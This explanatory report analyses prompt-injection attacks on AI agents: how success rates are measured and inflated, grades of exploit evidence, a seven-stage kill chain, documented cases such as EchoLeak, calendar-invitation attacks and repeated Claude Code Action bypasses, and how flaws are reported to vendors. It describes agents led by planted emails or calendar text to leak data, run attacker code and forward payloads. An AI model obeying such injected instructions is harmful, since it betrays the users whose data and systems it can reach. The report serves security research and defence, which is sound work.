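Even the one-attack figure is far higher than 3.4%, because the researchers used only attacks that had already succeeded. The test fairly simulates an attacker with a collection of proven attacks, but not one starting from nothing, who would have needed about 29 attempts for each success if they were as good as the average participant. The researchers' collection also worked on models that weren't in the competition, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

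### Errors in judging

Every success rate also depends on whoever or whatever decides that an attack succeeded. Write p for the true success rate, s for the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f for the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Then

measured ASR = p·s + (1 − p)·f

When real successes are rare, f affects the measured ASR much more than s does. If p is 0.5%, and the judge recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly passes 1% of failures, the measured ASR is 1.4%. That is nearly three times the true rate, and about two thirds of the recorded successes are actually failures.

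Repeated attempts magnify the effect of a judge's errors. If those errors were independent, a judge that mistook one in 740 failed attacks for a success would report a 2.0% success rate within 15 attempts against a model that nobody could break. Researchers who want to measure rates as low as those for Opus 5 therefore need an extremely accurate judge, or a program that checks whether the email went out.

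The 2026 competition used such a program in nearly all its scenarios, which limits the risk of false successes. The language model's pass mark of 7 is less certain because the researchers based it on experience with earlier competitions and didn't tune it on this one. In 2025, AI judges made the first decisions, and human experts could review appeals. Participants had little reason to appeal a success, so the appeals probably corrected more missed successes than false ones. Zou and colleagues, however, applied a stricter AI judge when they chose attacks for their benchmark.

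*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) examines nine pitfalls in research on language models and security, including the use of unchecked labels from a language model. A team of 15 researchers reviewed all 72 papers on the subject that appeared at leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024, with two reviewers for each paper. Every paper had at least one pitfall, at least in part, and the papers' authors discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls the reviewers found. Unchecked labels affected eight papers throughout and six in part. Authors discussed this pitfall in 60% of cases, an unusually high share.

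Not all of the pitfalls are relevant to attack success rates. Some concern training data, and many of the 72 papers use language models to find or repair bugs in ordinary software. The papers are also fairly old for the field, so current practice may be better.

### Unnamed versions and substitute models

The most common pitfall was failing to identify the model precisely. A name like "GPT-4" can cover several dated versions. Evertz and colleagues found this pitfall throughout 53 of the 72 papers (73.6%) and in parts of nine more, and none of the papers discussed it.

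Attack success rates can differ widely between versions of the same model. In one test, researchers gave models a secret key, told them to keep it confidential, and tried to extract it with 16 kinds of attack, making 1,000 attempts on each version. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.63% of attempts and the next in 16.11%. For GPT-4o, the rate fell from 1.01% in the first version to 0.10% in the second. If a paper specified only "GPT-3.5 Turbo", a defence could seem to cut the success rate by about 70% when only the version had changed.

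Open models have dated versions too, and people often run them in compressed form, storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. The attacks succeeded 18.21% of the time on an uncompressed copy of CodeLlama 7B and 69.52% of the time on a 2-bit copy from the same distributor. But a 2-bit copy of Llama 2 7B resisted the attacks better than the uncompressed one, so compression doesn't always make a model more vulnerable. Success rates also varied by distributor, at 15.49% and 58.16% for two 4-bit copies of CodeLlama 7B.

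In 34 papers (47.2%), researchers extended their conclusions from the models they tested to others without enough evidence. Small open models are tempting to test because they are cheap and easy to attack. Dziemian and colleagues' reruns suggest that the error depends on which model was tested and which one the conclusion is about. None of the sampled attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, so a high success rate on Qwen would not have predicted the stronger model's vulnerability. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model in the competition. Attacks found on a strong model may therefore support claims about weaker ones, although 44 attacks from 13 scenarios is a small sample.

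## From demonstration to deployable attack

In most of the tests described so far, the researchers ensured that the agent would read the payload. A criminal has to deliver the payload, and every later step has to work too. A deployable attack works from delivery to harm against targets the attacker does not control, and is worth the money and effort it takes. Most published attacks on agents are demonstrations, though some are much closer to being deployable than others.

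### Five grades of evidence

The table sorts the evidence for an attack into five grades, using the theft of the mail assistant's contract as the example. The last column gives the nearest level of "exploit maturity" in CVSS version 4, the standard score for the severity of a software vulnerability.

| Evidence | Example | What it supports | Exploit maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A test harness with a fake mailbox records a call that sends the contract | The model can follow such an instruction in that set-up | Usually none, since there is no product to score |
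| Own account | A researcher plants the text in their own mailbox, and the vendor's assistant obeys it | The product has the flaw | Proof-of-concept |
| Delivery to harm | The researcher emails a test mailbox from outside, with normal defences on, and the contract arrives | Every step can work in the same run | Proof-of-concept |
| Strangers | The same email works repeatedly on mailboxes that other people set up and use | An estimate of how often the attack works | Proof-of-concept |
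| Criminal use | Investigators trace a stolen contract back to a criminal's email | Somebody thought the attack worth doing, and it has at least one victim | Attacked |

Tenable's *CVSSv4 is Coming* defines the levels. "Unreported" means nobody knows of an exploit or proof-of-concept code. "Proof-of-concept" means someone has shown a proof of concept, but nobody has turned it into a reliable exploit and used it in real attacks. "Attacked" means observers have seen real attacks.

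CVSS assigns three of the five grades to the same level, so an attack that fooled a researcher's own assistant once is rated the same as one that fooled hundreds of volunteers' assistants. A company could use only the trial with volunteers to estimate how likely the attack is to work on its staff. Version 3.1 was slightly finer, with a "functional" level between "proof-of-concept" and "high" (Hive Pro, 2023).

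Definitions of "Attacked" also differ. Tenable's requires real attacks, while a guide by the developer anpa1200 also counts weaponised tools, so a kit on sale to criminals would qualify before anyone had used it in an attack. According to Rapid7 (2023), the affected organisation is responsible for assessing exploit maturity. A company that relies on the vendor's severity score may therefore be using a score that doesn't account for exploit maturity.

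Evidence from attacks on strangers is scarce because researchers shouldn't attack people without their consent. Criminal use doesn't automatically rank above the other grades of evidence, because criminals can try attacks that rarely work and may never take an interest in one that works on nearly everyone.

### What has to go right for the attacker

A malicious email must first reach the target's inbox. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the Copilot flaw mentioned earlier, assumes that spam filters let the attacker's message through because it contains only text and no malware. An attacker also has less reason to hijack an agent if the access needed to plant the injection already allows a simpler crime. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who controls the form fields on a shop's checkout page can collect card numbers without hijacking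 any agent.

Then the agent has to read the payload, preferably early in its run. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested 20 scenarios with the payload at five points in the run. The reported odds correspond to 12 successes when the payload came first, four at the second position, two at the third and none after that. Over the first three positions, the odds of success fell about threefold with each turn of delay. Twenty scenarios are too few to estimate that rate precisely, but if the mail assistant opens messages one at a time, the attacker would probably want the malicious message near the top of the inbox.

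Next, the model has to comply, which is what attack success rates mostly measure. The harness also has to permit the action. *ceLLMate* (2025) tested permissions separately, using a script that acted like a browser agent already under the attacker's full control, so compliance was certain. The script tried to create an access token on GitLab, a site where programmers share code, and rules enforced outside the agent blocked all 12 attacks. However, the test covered only two user tasks, and rules are easier to write for a narrow task than for a broad one like "deal with my inbox".

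An attacker needs a route for sending stolen data out. Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so the researchers who discovered EchoLeak had to find another way to get data to an outside server. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, cite a 2025 attack on Salesforce's Agentforce in which researchers showed that an attacker could get such a route for $5 by buying an expired web domain the product still trusted.

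Concealment may not matter to a thief who wants one contract, but it matters to one working through thousands of mailboxes, because the first user to report a strange email could get the remaining emails blocked.

The attack also has to be profitable. Criminals have to rehearse it, send the emails and read through stolen contracts for something worth selling. They could spend that time on ordinary phishing, which they already know how to do.

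### Eighty contracts from 10,000 emails

Suppose an attacker sends the payload to 10,000 users of the mail assistant, some of whom have turned on approval for outgoing mail. The probabilities below are invented.

| Step | Probability, given that the earlier steps happened |
|---|---|
| The email arrives and the assistant reads it | 0.5 |
| The model follows the payload | 0.05 |
| The harness allows the email, or the user approves it | 0.4 |
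| The right contract reaches the attacker | 0.8 |

P( theft ) = 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.008

The attack fails on 99.2% of targets, but the attacker can still expect 80 contracts. A campaign of this size is plausible. Reddy and Gujral report that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Microsoft 365 Copilot by mid-2024, and each business may have many users.

Multiplying average rates from separate studies can give the wrong answer because each probability depends on the earlier steps. Say half the users are careless. They give the assistant broad instructions and let it send mail freely, so the model complies 9% of the time and the email then goes out 70% of the time. For careful users, the figures are 1% and 10%. The averages are still 5% and 40%, but the expected number of thefts rises from 80 to 128 because the assistants that comply mostly belong to users who let them send mail freely.

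The expected number is also a poor predictor of any single campaign's result. If the 0.5 means that a spam filter is equally likely to stop every copy or let them all through, the attacker gets either nothing or about 160 contracts.

A defender can intervene at any of the four steps. If the model's compliance rate fell to 0.2%, which was Opus 5's rate for a single attempt on Gray Swan's benchmark, the attacker could expect about three contracts. If users had to approve every outgoing email and approved only 2% of the malicious ones, the attacker could expect four, without any change to the model.

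If the original campaign costs $4,000, the attacker profits only if the stolen contracts are worth more than $50 each on average. An attacker who wants one particular company's contract has only a 0.8% chance of getting it with each email and would probably try something else.

### Starting the attacker's task and finishing it

WASP is a benchmark that measures whether web agents comply with an injected instruction separately from whether they carry out the steps that follow. Evtimov and colleagues built it on working copies of GitLab and a Reddit-style forum, cut off from the real sites. The attacker can post an issue or a comment, as any user of those sites could, but can't change the page layout or create pop-ups. The 21 attacker goals include deleting the user's project and changing the email address on their account. Each goal is paired with two easy user tasks and two styles of injection,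 which makes 84 cases.

The researchers measured success in two ways. A language model judged whether the agent had been diverted from the user's task, and a program checked whether the attacker's goal had been achieved by the end. The attacks diverted agents in 17% to 86% of cases, depending on the model and set-up, but achieved the attacker's goal in only 0% to 17%. The counts below are calculated from the published rates. Those in the last column rest on the assumption that every attack that achieved its goal was also judged to have diverted the agent.

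| Agent | Started | Finished | Finished, as a share of started |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 72 of 84 | 14 | 19% |
| GPT-4o, with screenshots | 36 of 84 | 3 | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 45 of 84 | 3 | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained to rank instructions by source | 45 of 84 | 0 | 0% |

Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". After following the injection, the agents often clicked the wrong thing or went back to the user's request. The agents tested on ordinary tasks from an older benchmark, which used the same two sites, also did poorly, completing between 2% and 21%. Such incompetence protects users only until the agents improve, and o1, which did best on the ordinary tasks, also completed the most attacks.

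Even these low rates come from tests that removed some of the attacker's difficulties. Each test began by sending the agent to the page with the injection, so the agent was certain to receive and read it. The attacker also knew the user's request. When the researchers withheld that request from the attacker, the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 started the attacker's task fell from 50% to 32%, and the share in which it finished the task fell from 3.6% to zero. That comparison used a system prompt warning the model about injections.

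WASP's own attacks are now too weak to reveal much about newer systems. In *Prismata* (2026), one of them succeeded only once against an undefended agent, while the paper's main set of attacks succeeded 85.5% of the time on average. The defence under test cut that figure to 0.7%. In *MUZZLE* (2026), automatically generated attacks reached the attacker's goal in 86.7% of runs, compared with 20% for WASP's fixed templates. However, the researchers chose goals for which they already had a confirmed working attack, so the 86.7% measures how reliably a known attack works again, not the chance of finding one.

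*ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, covers more sites and models. It tests attacks on agents built on eight models across nine simulated websites, with 100 runs for each combination. The attacker used the results of each run to choose the next attack. Malicious pop-ups got the agent to click in 52.4% of runs and achieved the attacker's goal in 17.1%. If every successful attack required a click, the attacker achieved its goal in about a third of the runs where the agent clicked.

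GPT-4o appears in both studies with the same basic harness. In WASP, it completed about 8% of the attacks it started. In Huang and colleagues' pop-up tests, it clicked in 83.3% of runs and achieved the attacker's goal in 42.3%, so it completed about half of the attacks it started. It was the same model, several generations old by then, so improvements in agents can't explain the difference. Huang and colleagues' goals include simple ones, such as reaching a certain page, and their attacker adapted to the agent. Agents' incompetence seems to have protected users only from attacks with more complicated goals.

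The newest models in the study rarely clicked. For any type of web-page attack, GPT-6.1 Sol did so in at most 5.4% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in at most 2.3%. Sonnet 5.5's overall ASR is still 15.2%, because that figure includes attacks that add the payload to the user's own instruction. Those attacks succeeded 32.9% of the time on Sonnet 5.5 and 32.5% on GPT-6.1 Sol. An outsider normally can't change the user's instruction without getting the user to paste something in, so the overall figure overstates the danger from a malicious web page.

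Huang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if its effect remains when the agent stops. That makes sense for a changed setting, which the agent can change back, but it could miss real harm from a theft, because an agent can't retrieve a stolen contract after sending it.

### The seven-stage model

Brodt and colleagues describe attacks on agents with a "kill chain", a model that security analysts use to divide an intrusion into stages. They think some prompt injections now resemble malware, and they call these promptware. The examples in the table are based on the mail assistant.

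| Stage | What happens | Mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The payload enters the model's context | The assistant opens the stranger's email |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something its training or instructions forbid | It accepts orders from the email |
| Reconnaissance | The payload makes the model find out what it can reach | It looks for valuable attachments |
| Persistence | The payload survives beyond one use | The email stays in the mailbox, and the assistant reads it again next week |
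| Command and control | The attacker keeps sending new instructions | The assistant repeatedly checks a page that the attacker edits |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, programs or people | The assistant forwards the payload to the user's contacts |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets what they came for | The contract leaves the mailbox |

Attackers can skip or combine stages, though command and control requires persistence. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) likewise treats the model's stages as optional and notes that they need not run in order. The model describes what the attacker does, so it has no stage for profit, and it treats evasion as part of the other stages.

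The paper covers 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. It gives three different counts of those with at least four stages: at least 21 in the abstract, at least 15 in the introduction, and 22 in the summary table. Counting the rows of the detailed table also gives 22, of which 13 attacks have four stages and nine have five. The count for 2025 and 2026 alone is 15.

Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have grown more elaborate. None of the three cases from 2023 had four stages, compared with seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 in 2025–26. The increase since 2024, from 58% to 71%, is small given how few cases there are. Brodt and colleagues also chose prominent examples, and people who present attacks at conferences have an incentive to add stages. The list is therefore better evidence of what researchers have built than of what attackers typically do.

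More stages don't make an attack more deployable, since each stage the attacker relies on is another thing that can fail. Lateral movement is an exception because it can add victims. Imagine that each mail assistant that gives up a contract also forwards the payload to 50 contacts who use the same assistant. With a success rate of 0.8%, each theft leads to 50 × 0.008 = 0.4 more, and the original 80 thefts grow to

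80 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …) = 80 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 133

If each person had 125 such contacts, every theft would lead to one more on average, and the attack could keep spreading by itself. Few people have that many contacts who use the same assistant, though employees of a large company might come close.

### EchoLeak, calendar invitations and Freysa

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is the best-documented attack shown to work from delivery to harm. The security company Aim Labs showed that someone with no account at the target company could email an employee and later receive confidential data from that employee's Copilot. The attack got past a filter for injected instructions, a filter on links in Copilot's answers, and a browser rule against contacting unknown sites. It also kept Copilot from mentioning the email, so the user had little reason to suspect anything.

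The attack is called "zero-click" because the user didn't have to click on anything. However, the user did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the attacker's email. This condition is easy to meet, since people use Copilot to ask questions, but it means the agent was not certain to read the payload.

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the finished patch to May. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical. Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind but also relay Microsoft's statement that there was no evidence of its use in the wild, so "real-world" here describes the product. The claim to be first is also open to question, because Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First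 Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, though in those the data left when the user clicked a link.

EchoLeak showed that every step of the attack could work against Copilot with its defences on. One working chain doesn't establish how often the attack would have succeeded on other companies' mailboxes, with different settings and user questions.

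Attacks on Google's assistants through calendar invitations have reached a similar level. Anyone who knows a person's address can usually send them an invitation, so delivery is easy. In August 2025, researchers including Ben Nassi, who also co-wrote the seven-stage model, showed that an invitation could make Google's assistant operate smart-home devices and start covert surveillance over Zoom. Brodt and colleagues list five stages for this attack. In December 2025, Noma Security reported that sharing a calendar invitation or a document was enough to make Gemini Enterprise leak company data.

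The earlier demonstration is more alarming because it affected someone's home. The later one looks more useful to a criminal, because company data can be sold, while opening a stranger's windows has no obvious buyer. Neither demonstration shows how well the attacks would work against strangers. But calendar invitations worked as a route twice in five months, which suggests that fixing one attack didn't close off the route entirely.

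The Freysa case is harder to grade. In November 2024, someone persuaded an AI agent to transfer about $47,000 in cryptocurrency, partly by posing as an administrator. Brodt and colleagues call this the first real financial impact of promptware. The attacker won real money from a target they did not control, but Freysa was a public game in which people paid to try to win that money, and the 482nd attempt won. The rules provided delivery, permission and a route out, so the case is mostly evidence about compliance.

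### Attacks in use

The best public count of injections by outsiders comes from Google, which searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse* dates the report to 23 April 2026. Google's researchers searched for phrases common in prompt injections, had Gemini classify the results, and then reviewed the classified results by hand. Most results of a simple search are harmless, such as articles that explain prompt injection.

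Many of the remaining injections were pranks or attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business. A small number were meant to steal data, and others to make the agent delete the files on the user's computer. Google saw a 32% increase in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026.

Google's post confirms that percentage but gives no number of pages, so the increase could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The researchers studied text on web pages and did not measure how many agents read it, obeyed it or harmed anyone. They thought the file-deletion injections were unlikely to succeed, and they saw few advanced attacks even though security researchers had published working methods in 2025. Most of the people behind the malicious text seemed to be running experiments or playing pranks.

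The count probably misses some of the more serious attempts. The archive excludes most social media and pages behind a login, and it can't include private email, which an attacker would use to reach the mail assistant. A search for familiar phrases will also miss a payload written to look like ordinary business text, as EchoLeak's was. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

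Confirmed thefts are few, and some are hard to interpret. Brodt and colleagues cite the loss of about 55 ether, worth roughly $100,000, from the cryptocurrency agent AIXBT in March 2025 as an example of this kind of attack. They rely on two news reports whose headlines disagree. According to one, the agent was "scammed" into sending the money; according to the other, a hacker gained unauthorised access to a dashboard. If the second headline is right, this was at least partly an ordinary break-in. The case of the coding agent Cline, covered in the next section, is also relevant to how quickly a reported flaw can become a real attack.

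The evidence for agent misuse is stronger, since the GTG-1002 campaign had about 30 real targets and, according to Anthropic, a few successes. A malicious user doesn't need to get a message past a spam filter or hope that the agent opens it, which may be partly why this kind of attack reached real victims at that scale first. Easier detection may also explain the difference, since a model developer can monitor its own customers' accounts for misuse, while the victim of an indirect injection may see only a normal-looking answer.

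### What one working example proves

If a vendor claims that strangers can't make its assistant leak mail, a single email that does so refutes the claim, however many others failed. The researcher doesn't need a large sample or any actual victims. The attack can even be too expensive for any criminal to use, as long as it stays within the threat model the vendor had in mind.

If a vendor claims that few customers will lose mail to prompt injection, one working attack email does little to test that claim. Whether the claim is true depends on how likely each step of the attack is to succeed, how many people send such emails, and what the stolen mail is worth. Even a complete demonstration like EchoLeak shows only that every step could succeed against that product at that time.

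Researchers sometimes make this distinction themselves. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) describes multi-step attacks on two commercial agents. The researchers kept at most one successful attack for each normal run, which left 479 after review. Because they kept only successful attacks, they present the set as evidence that such attacks are feasible and warn that it doesn't measure how often attacks succeed.

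But attackers select too, rehearsing their attacks and sending only the best payload. Tests that rerun known attacks, such as MUZZLE's, are closer to this practice than an average over every attempt. They still start with an agent that is about to read the payload, so they can't measure how likely the payload is to reach the agent or how likely real users are to choose the tested settings.

The small number of known victims is some evidence that the danger has been limited so far. Google searched the open web for the published attack methods and found little sign of them, which suggests that criminals had easier options or found the attacks unreliable. These findings are weaker evidence about private channels, where a successful theft may leave no trace that the user can see. They are even weaker evidence about attacks next year, because more competent agents are also better at completing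 an attacker's task.

A vendor can act before knowing how likely an attack is to succeed. Measuring how often it would work on real users is slow and expensive, while closing one route by which data leaves the product may take a few weeks. A complete demonstration is usually enough reason to close that route. It is a much weaker basis for telling customers that the attack is likely to succeed against them, or that the assistant is secure once the route is closed.

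## Reporting a flaw to the vendor

Suppose a researcher emails a test mailbox from outside and gets the mail assistant to send the contract to the researcher's address. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher reports the attack to the vendor, which reproduces it, decides whether it counts as a flaw, repairs the product and publishes an advisory. The researcher then publishes the details.

This routine was developed for ordinary software, where a bug usually behaves the same way every time and has one owner, who can fix it in the code. An agent, however, may follow the instructions in an email one day and ignore the same email the next. The weakness may also be in a model that dozens of other products use, and the vendor may only be able to make the attack succeed less often.

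### Who should get the report

The assistant's vendor is the obvious recipient of a report, but it may have bought the model from another company, whose other customers would then have the same problem. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, describe researchers who asked them where to report flaws affecting several AI developers. The answer was often several places, each with its own form.

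Even a flaw in one project can be reported to either of two vendors. Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent, used an automated job on the code-sharing site GitHub to read incoming bug reports. The job ran Claude Code Action, Anthropic's tool for using its coding agent on GitHub, with settings chosen by Cline that let any GitHub user trigger it. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this to Cline, which could remove the job. Anthropic could have made such settings safer for every project that used them. According to trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials*, Anthropic received other reports about misconfigurations of the action in January 2026.

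Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and databases of AI incidents. Of these, 9 allow public disclosure, 8 coordinate with other organisations, and only 3 allow anonymous reports. The table shows six of the systems.

| System | What it takes | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports | Public disclosure | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
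| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google (AI reward programme) | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 4 | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI (content reports) | Safety incidents in its own systems | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No | No |
| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
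| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents in any system | 15 | 53 | No | No | Yes |

Three developers' programmes receive credit in the coordination column, but this probably overstates how much coordination happens in practice. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A researcher who tells only one developer therefore can't assume that the others will hear about it.

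The CERT Coordination Center, based at Carnegie Mellon University, has long handled software flaws that affect many vendors, but few of the AI researchers consulted knew of it. Involving more companies means that more people learn about a flaw before it is fixed, and if everyone agrees to wait for everyone else, publication is delayed until the slowest vendor is ready.

### The common form

Longpre and colleagues built a reporting form, also called FLARE-AI. Between June and August 2025, they consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT. Researchers wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted enough detail to reproduce a problem and decide how urgent it was. Developers said they needed to know the model, its version, how the researcher accessed it and the researcher's location, which can affect what laws apply. Most existing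 forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to a free-text box.

The new form starts with three yes/no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the third is yes, the normal process ends and the form shows guidance on which authorities to contact, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The first two answers determine which later questions appear, so a reporter describes a malicious actor only if one is plausible.

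The form has six compulsory fields and up to 30 on its longest version. The fields cover the affected system, the type of flaw, any tactics an attacker would use, the impact, the possible harm and the policy the behaviour may violate. The software then produces a machine-readable report and suggests where to send it. The reporter can just download the report, or send it to several developers, agencies and databases at once. The service does not store reports by default, which avoids creating a central collection of unfixed flaws that attackers would want to steal.

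Several organisations have committed to receiving these reports. Researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to changes in its wording and options. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. The form also can't make a vendor read its messages, and Cline's main problem turned out to be that it didn't read them.

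### Reproducing an attack that often fails

A good report on the mail assistant would include the user's request, the assistant's permissions and filters, and the number of attempts and successes. A vendor that doesn't know the success rate may give up too early. If an email works 10% of the time, a vendor that runs ten independent tests has about a 35% chance of seeing no successes, and might then close a correct report as impossible to reproduce. It would need 29 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

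The same arithmetic applies after the repair. Suppose the vendor retrains the model or adds a filter, and the email now works 1% of the time. Repeating the 29 tests would produce no success about 75% of the time, so the vendor and the researcher could both honestly believe that the flaw was gone. They would need 299 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If an attacker then sent the email to 10,000 users and the assistant read every copy, about 100 attacks would succeed.

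Some attacks on agents work more reliably. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, reports that the model carried out his instructions in every attempt on a copy of Cline's project. Repairs also vary in reliability. Removing a tool from the agent blocks every attack that needs that tool, while retraining only changes how likely an attack is to succeed. Users can't tell from an advisory marked "fixed" which kind of repair they have received.

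### What counts as in scope

Before fixing a reported flaw, a vendor decides whether to accept responsibility for it. The table compares vendors' written rules with how they handled particular reports.

| Vendor | Written scope | Handling of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Three of its four categories of prompt attack qualify for its AI reward programme; content violations go to other channels | Accepted an injection flaw in its coding agent, Gemini CLI, rated 10.0 |
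| OpenAI | Separate channels for vulnerabilities and safety incidents, which can cover the same flaw | Changed its own Codex workflow after a report |
| Anthropic | Vulnerabilities in its own systems; a separate bounty for model safety | Accepted several flaws in Claude Code Action and declined one in Claude Desktop |
| Microsoft | Not among the 12 systems in the FLARE-AI survey | Fixed EchoLeak; its subsidiary GitHub paid a bounty for an injection flaw in Copilot Agent |

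Google separates many jailbreaks from prompt injection. If a user gets a model to write something offensive, the output may violate content rules without exposing another person's data. It makes sense to send that report to a different team, since a security engineer can't fix the problem with a software patch. But jailbreaks and injections can overlap, and a researcher then has to guess which part of the attack the vendor will care about. Longpre and colleagues found that scope often remained unclear even after a careful reading of the rules.

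Reports that vendors have already ruled on give a better idea of what they accept. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes an attack in which untrusted text reached a privileged run even though it was written after the cutoff for authorised content. Anthropic rated the attack's severity 7.5, or high. CodeAnt AI distinguishes this from "ordinary prompt injection" because the product failed to enforce its own rule about which text it could use. A vendor can more easily accept an attack as a flaw when it breaks a stated rule than when the model is misled by text it has read.

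### A flaw outside the threat model

In February 2026, the security company LayerX published an attack on Claude Desktop, Anthropic's program for using Claude on a personal computer. Users can add extensions that, for example, connect Claude to a calendar or let it run commands on the computer. The attacker puts instructions in a calendar event. If the user then asks Claude vaguely to deal with recent calendar events, Claude may follow the instructions and run the attacker's code.

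In *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, LayerX gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and says it affected 50 extensions. LayerX argues that the extensions run unsandboxed with the user's full account privileges, and that Claude can pass information from a low-risk extension to a high-risk one without the user's knowledge or consent.

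Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that Anthropic declined to fix the flaw, saying it "falls outside our current threat model". Filae's *On the Threat Model* (2026) quotes in full the passage in which Anthropic described the feature as a local development tool that works within the user's own environment. On this view, the user is responsible for the combination of extensions because the user chose them and gave them their powers.

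An article reposted on longform.social quotes a defender of that position, who says nobody can "fix" an agent's ability to chain actions together because that is its purpose. The defender says companies should control which extensions their staff install, as they would with any privileged software. But the defender also says Anthropic should improve its permission boundaries and prompt handling, and so accepts that the product could be safer.

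Anthropic's answer would be convincing if the attacker already controlled the user's computer. Here the attacker only has to get an event into the user's calendar, which strangers can often do by sending an invitation, so outside text can reach the program even if it runs locally. LayerX's score also deserves some caution, since the company sells security products and the attack requires a user who has the right extensions and makes a sufficiently vague request. This was probably a real flaw, less severe than a perfect 10 suggests, that Anthropic could have addressed by requiring approval before Claude ran code in response to calendar text.

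Anthropic had treated an earlier report about extensions differently. Koi Security found injection flaws in three official extensions, for Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic's programme confirmed them as high severity, with a score of 8.9. Koi could point to particular extensions that Anthropic had published, and flaws of that kind are easier to assign to an engineer than LayerX's objection, which was to how Claude combines extensions that may each work as designed.

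If the vendor has said it won't fix a flaw, the researcher has no reason to wait for a fix before publishing. Publication may also be the only way for users to learn that they need to protect themselves.

### Novee's repeated bounties

Elad Meged of Novee Security tested coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the vendors' own GitHub projects with default settings, so the companies could not blame a customer's careless setup. His findings became public in late July 2026, and he presented the details at the Black Hat conference in August.

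A researcher found three successive flaws in Claude Code Action, each after Anthropic had patched the one before. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, describes the common fault as a handoff in which one part of the harness labels something safe and a later part relies on that label while using more power than the label accounted for. For example, a command that only reads a file may be harmless until another component publishes its output.

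Anthropic paid bounties in every round. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Meged says each patch showed him where the company had moved the boundary, and so where to look next. He adds that the patches weren't lazy. Each fixed the flaw he had reported, and the attacks became harder to detect.

Anthropic's decision about scope also affected the sequence of events. According to *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, a set of notes on Meged's talk, Anthropic first said that the agent's ability to read files outside its workspace was not part of its threat model, but that it would be interested in data theft. Meged then used that ability to steal secrets. Anthropic blocked the route he had used to send the secrets out but still let the agent read the files, and he found another route. The three rounds took about three months.

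Meged thinks paying per bypass sends the wrong signal. A vendor can pay generously for each finding and mark it closed, even though all the findings come from the same design. He contrasts this with Google's response to the Gemini CLI report, which changed how the program decides which folders and commands to trust.

OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces Google's advisory of 24 April, which rates the flaw's severity at 10.0 and credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security. Before the fix, Gemini CLI automatically trusted the folder it worked in when it ran unattended, even if a stranger had supplied the files. In one mode, it also ignored the detailed list of permitted commands. The new version requires explicit trust and enforces the list. The advisory warns that some customers will have to change their settings to keep their automated jobs working properly, which may help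 explain why vendors prefer narrow patches.

It isn't clear that bounties were the problem. Google's two finders reported through its reward programme, so paying for a specific bug didn't prevent a redesign there. The bounties also presumably gave Meged a reason to keep testing Anthropic's product after the first patch. Anthropic seems to have had no point at which repeated reports would trigger a review of the whole design. A vendor could keep paying for each bypass and also review the design after, say, the second related one.

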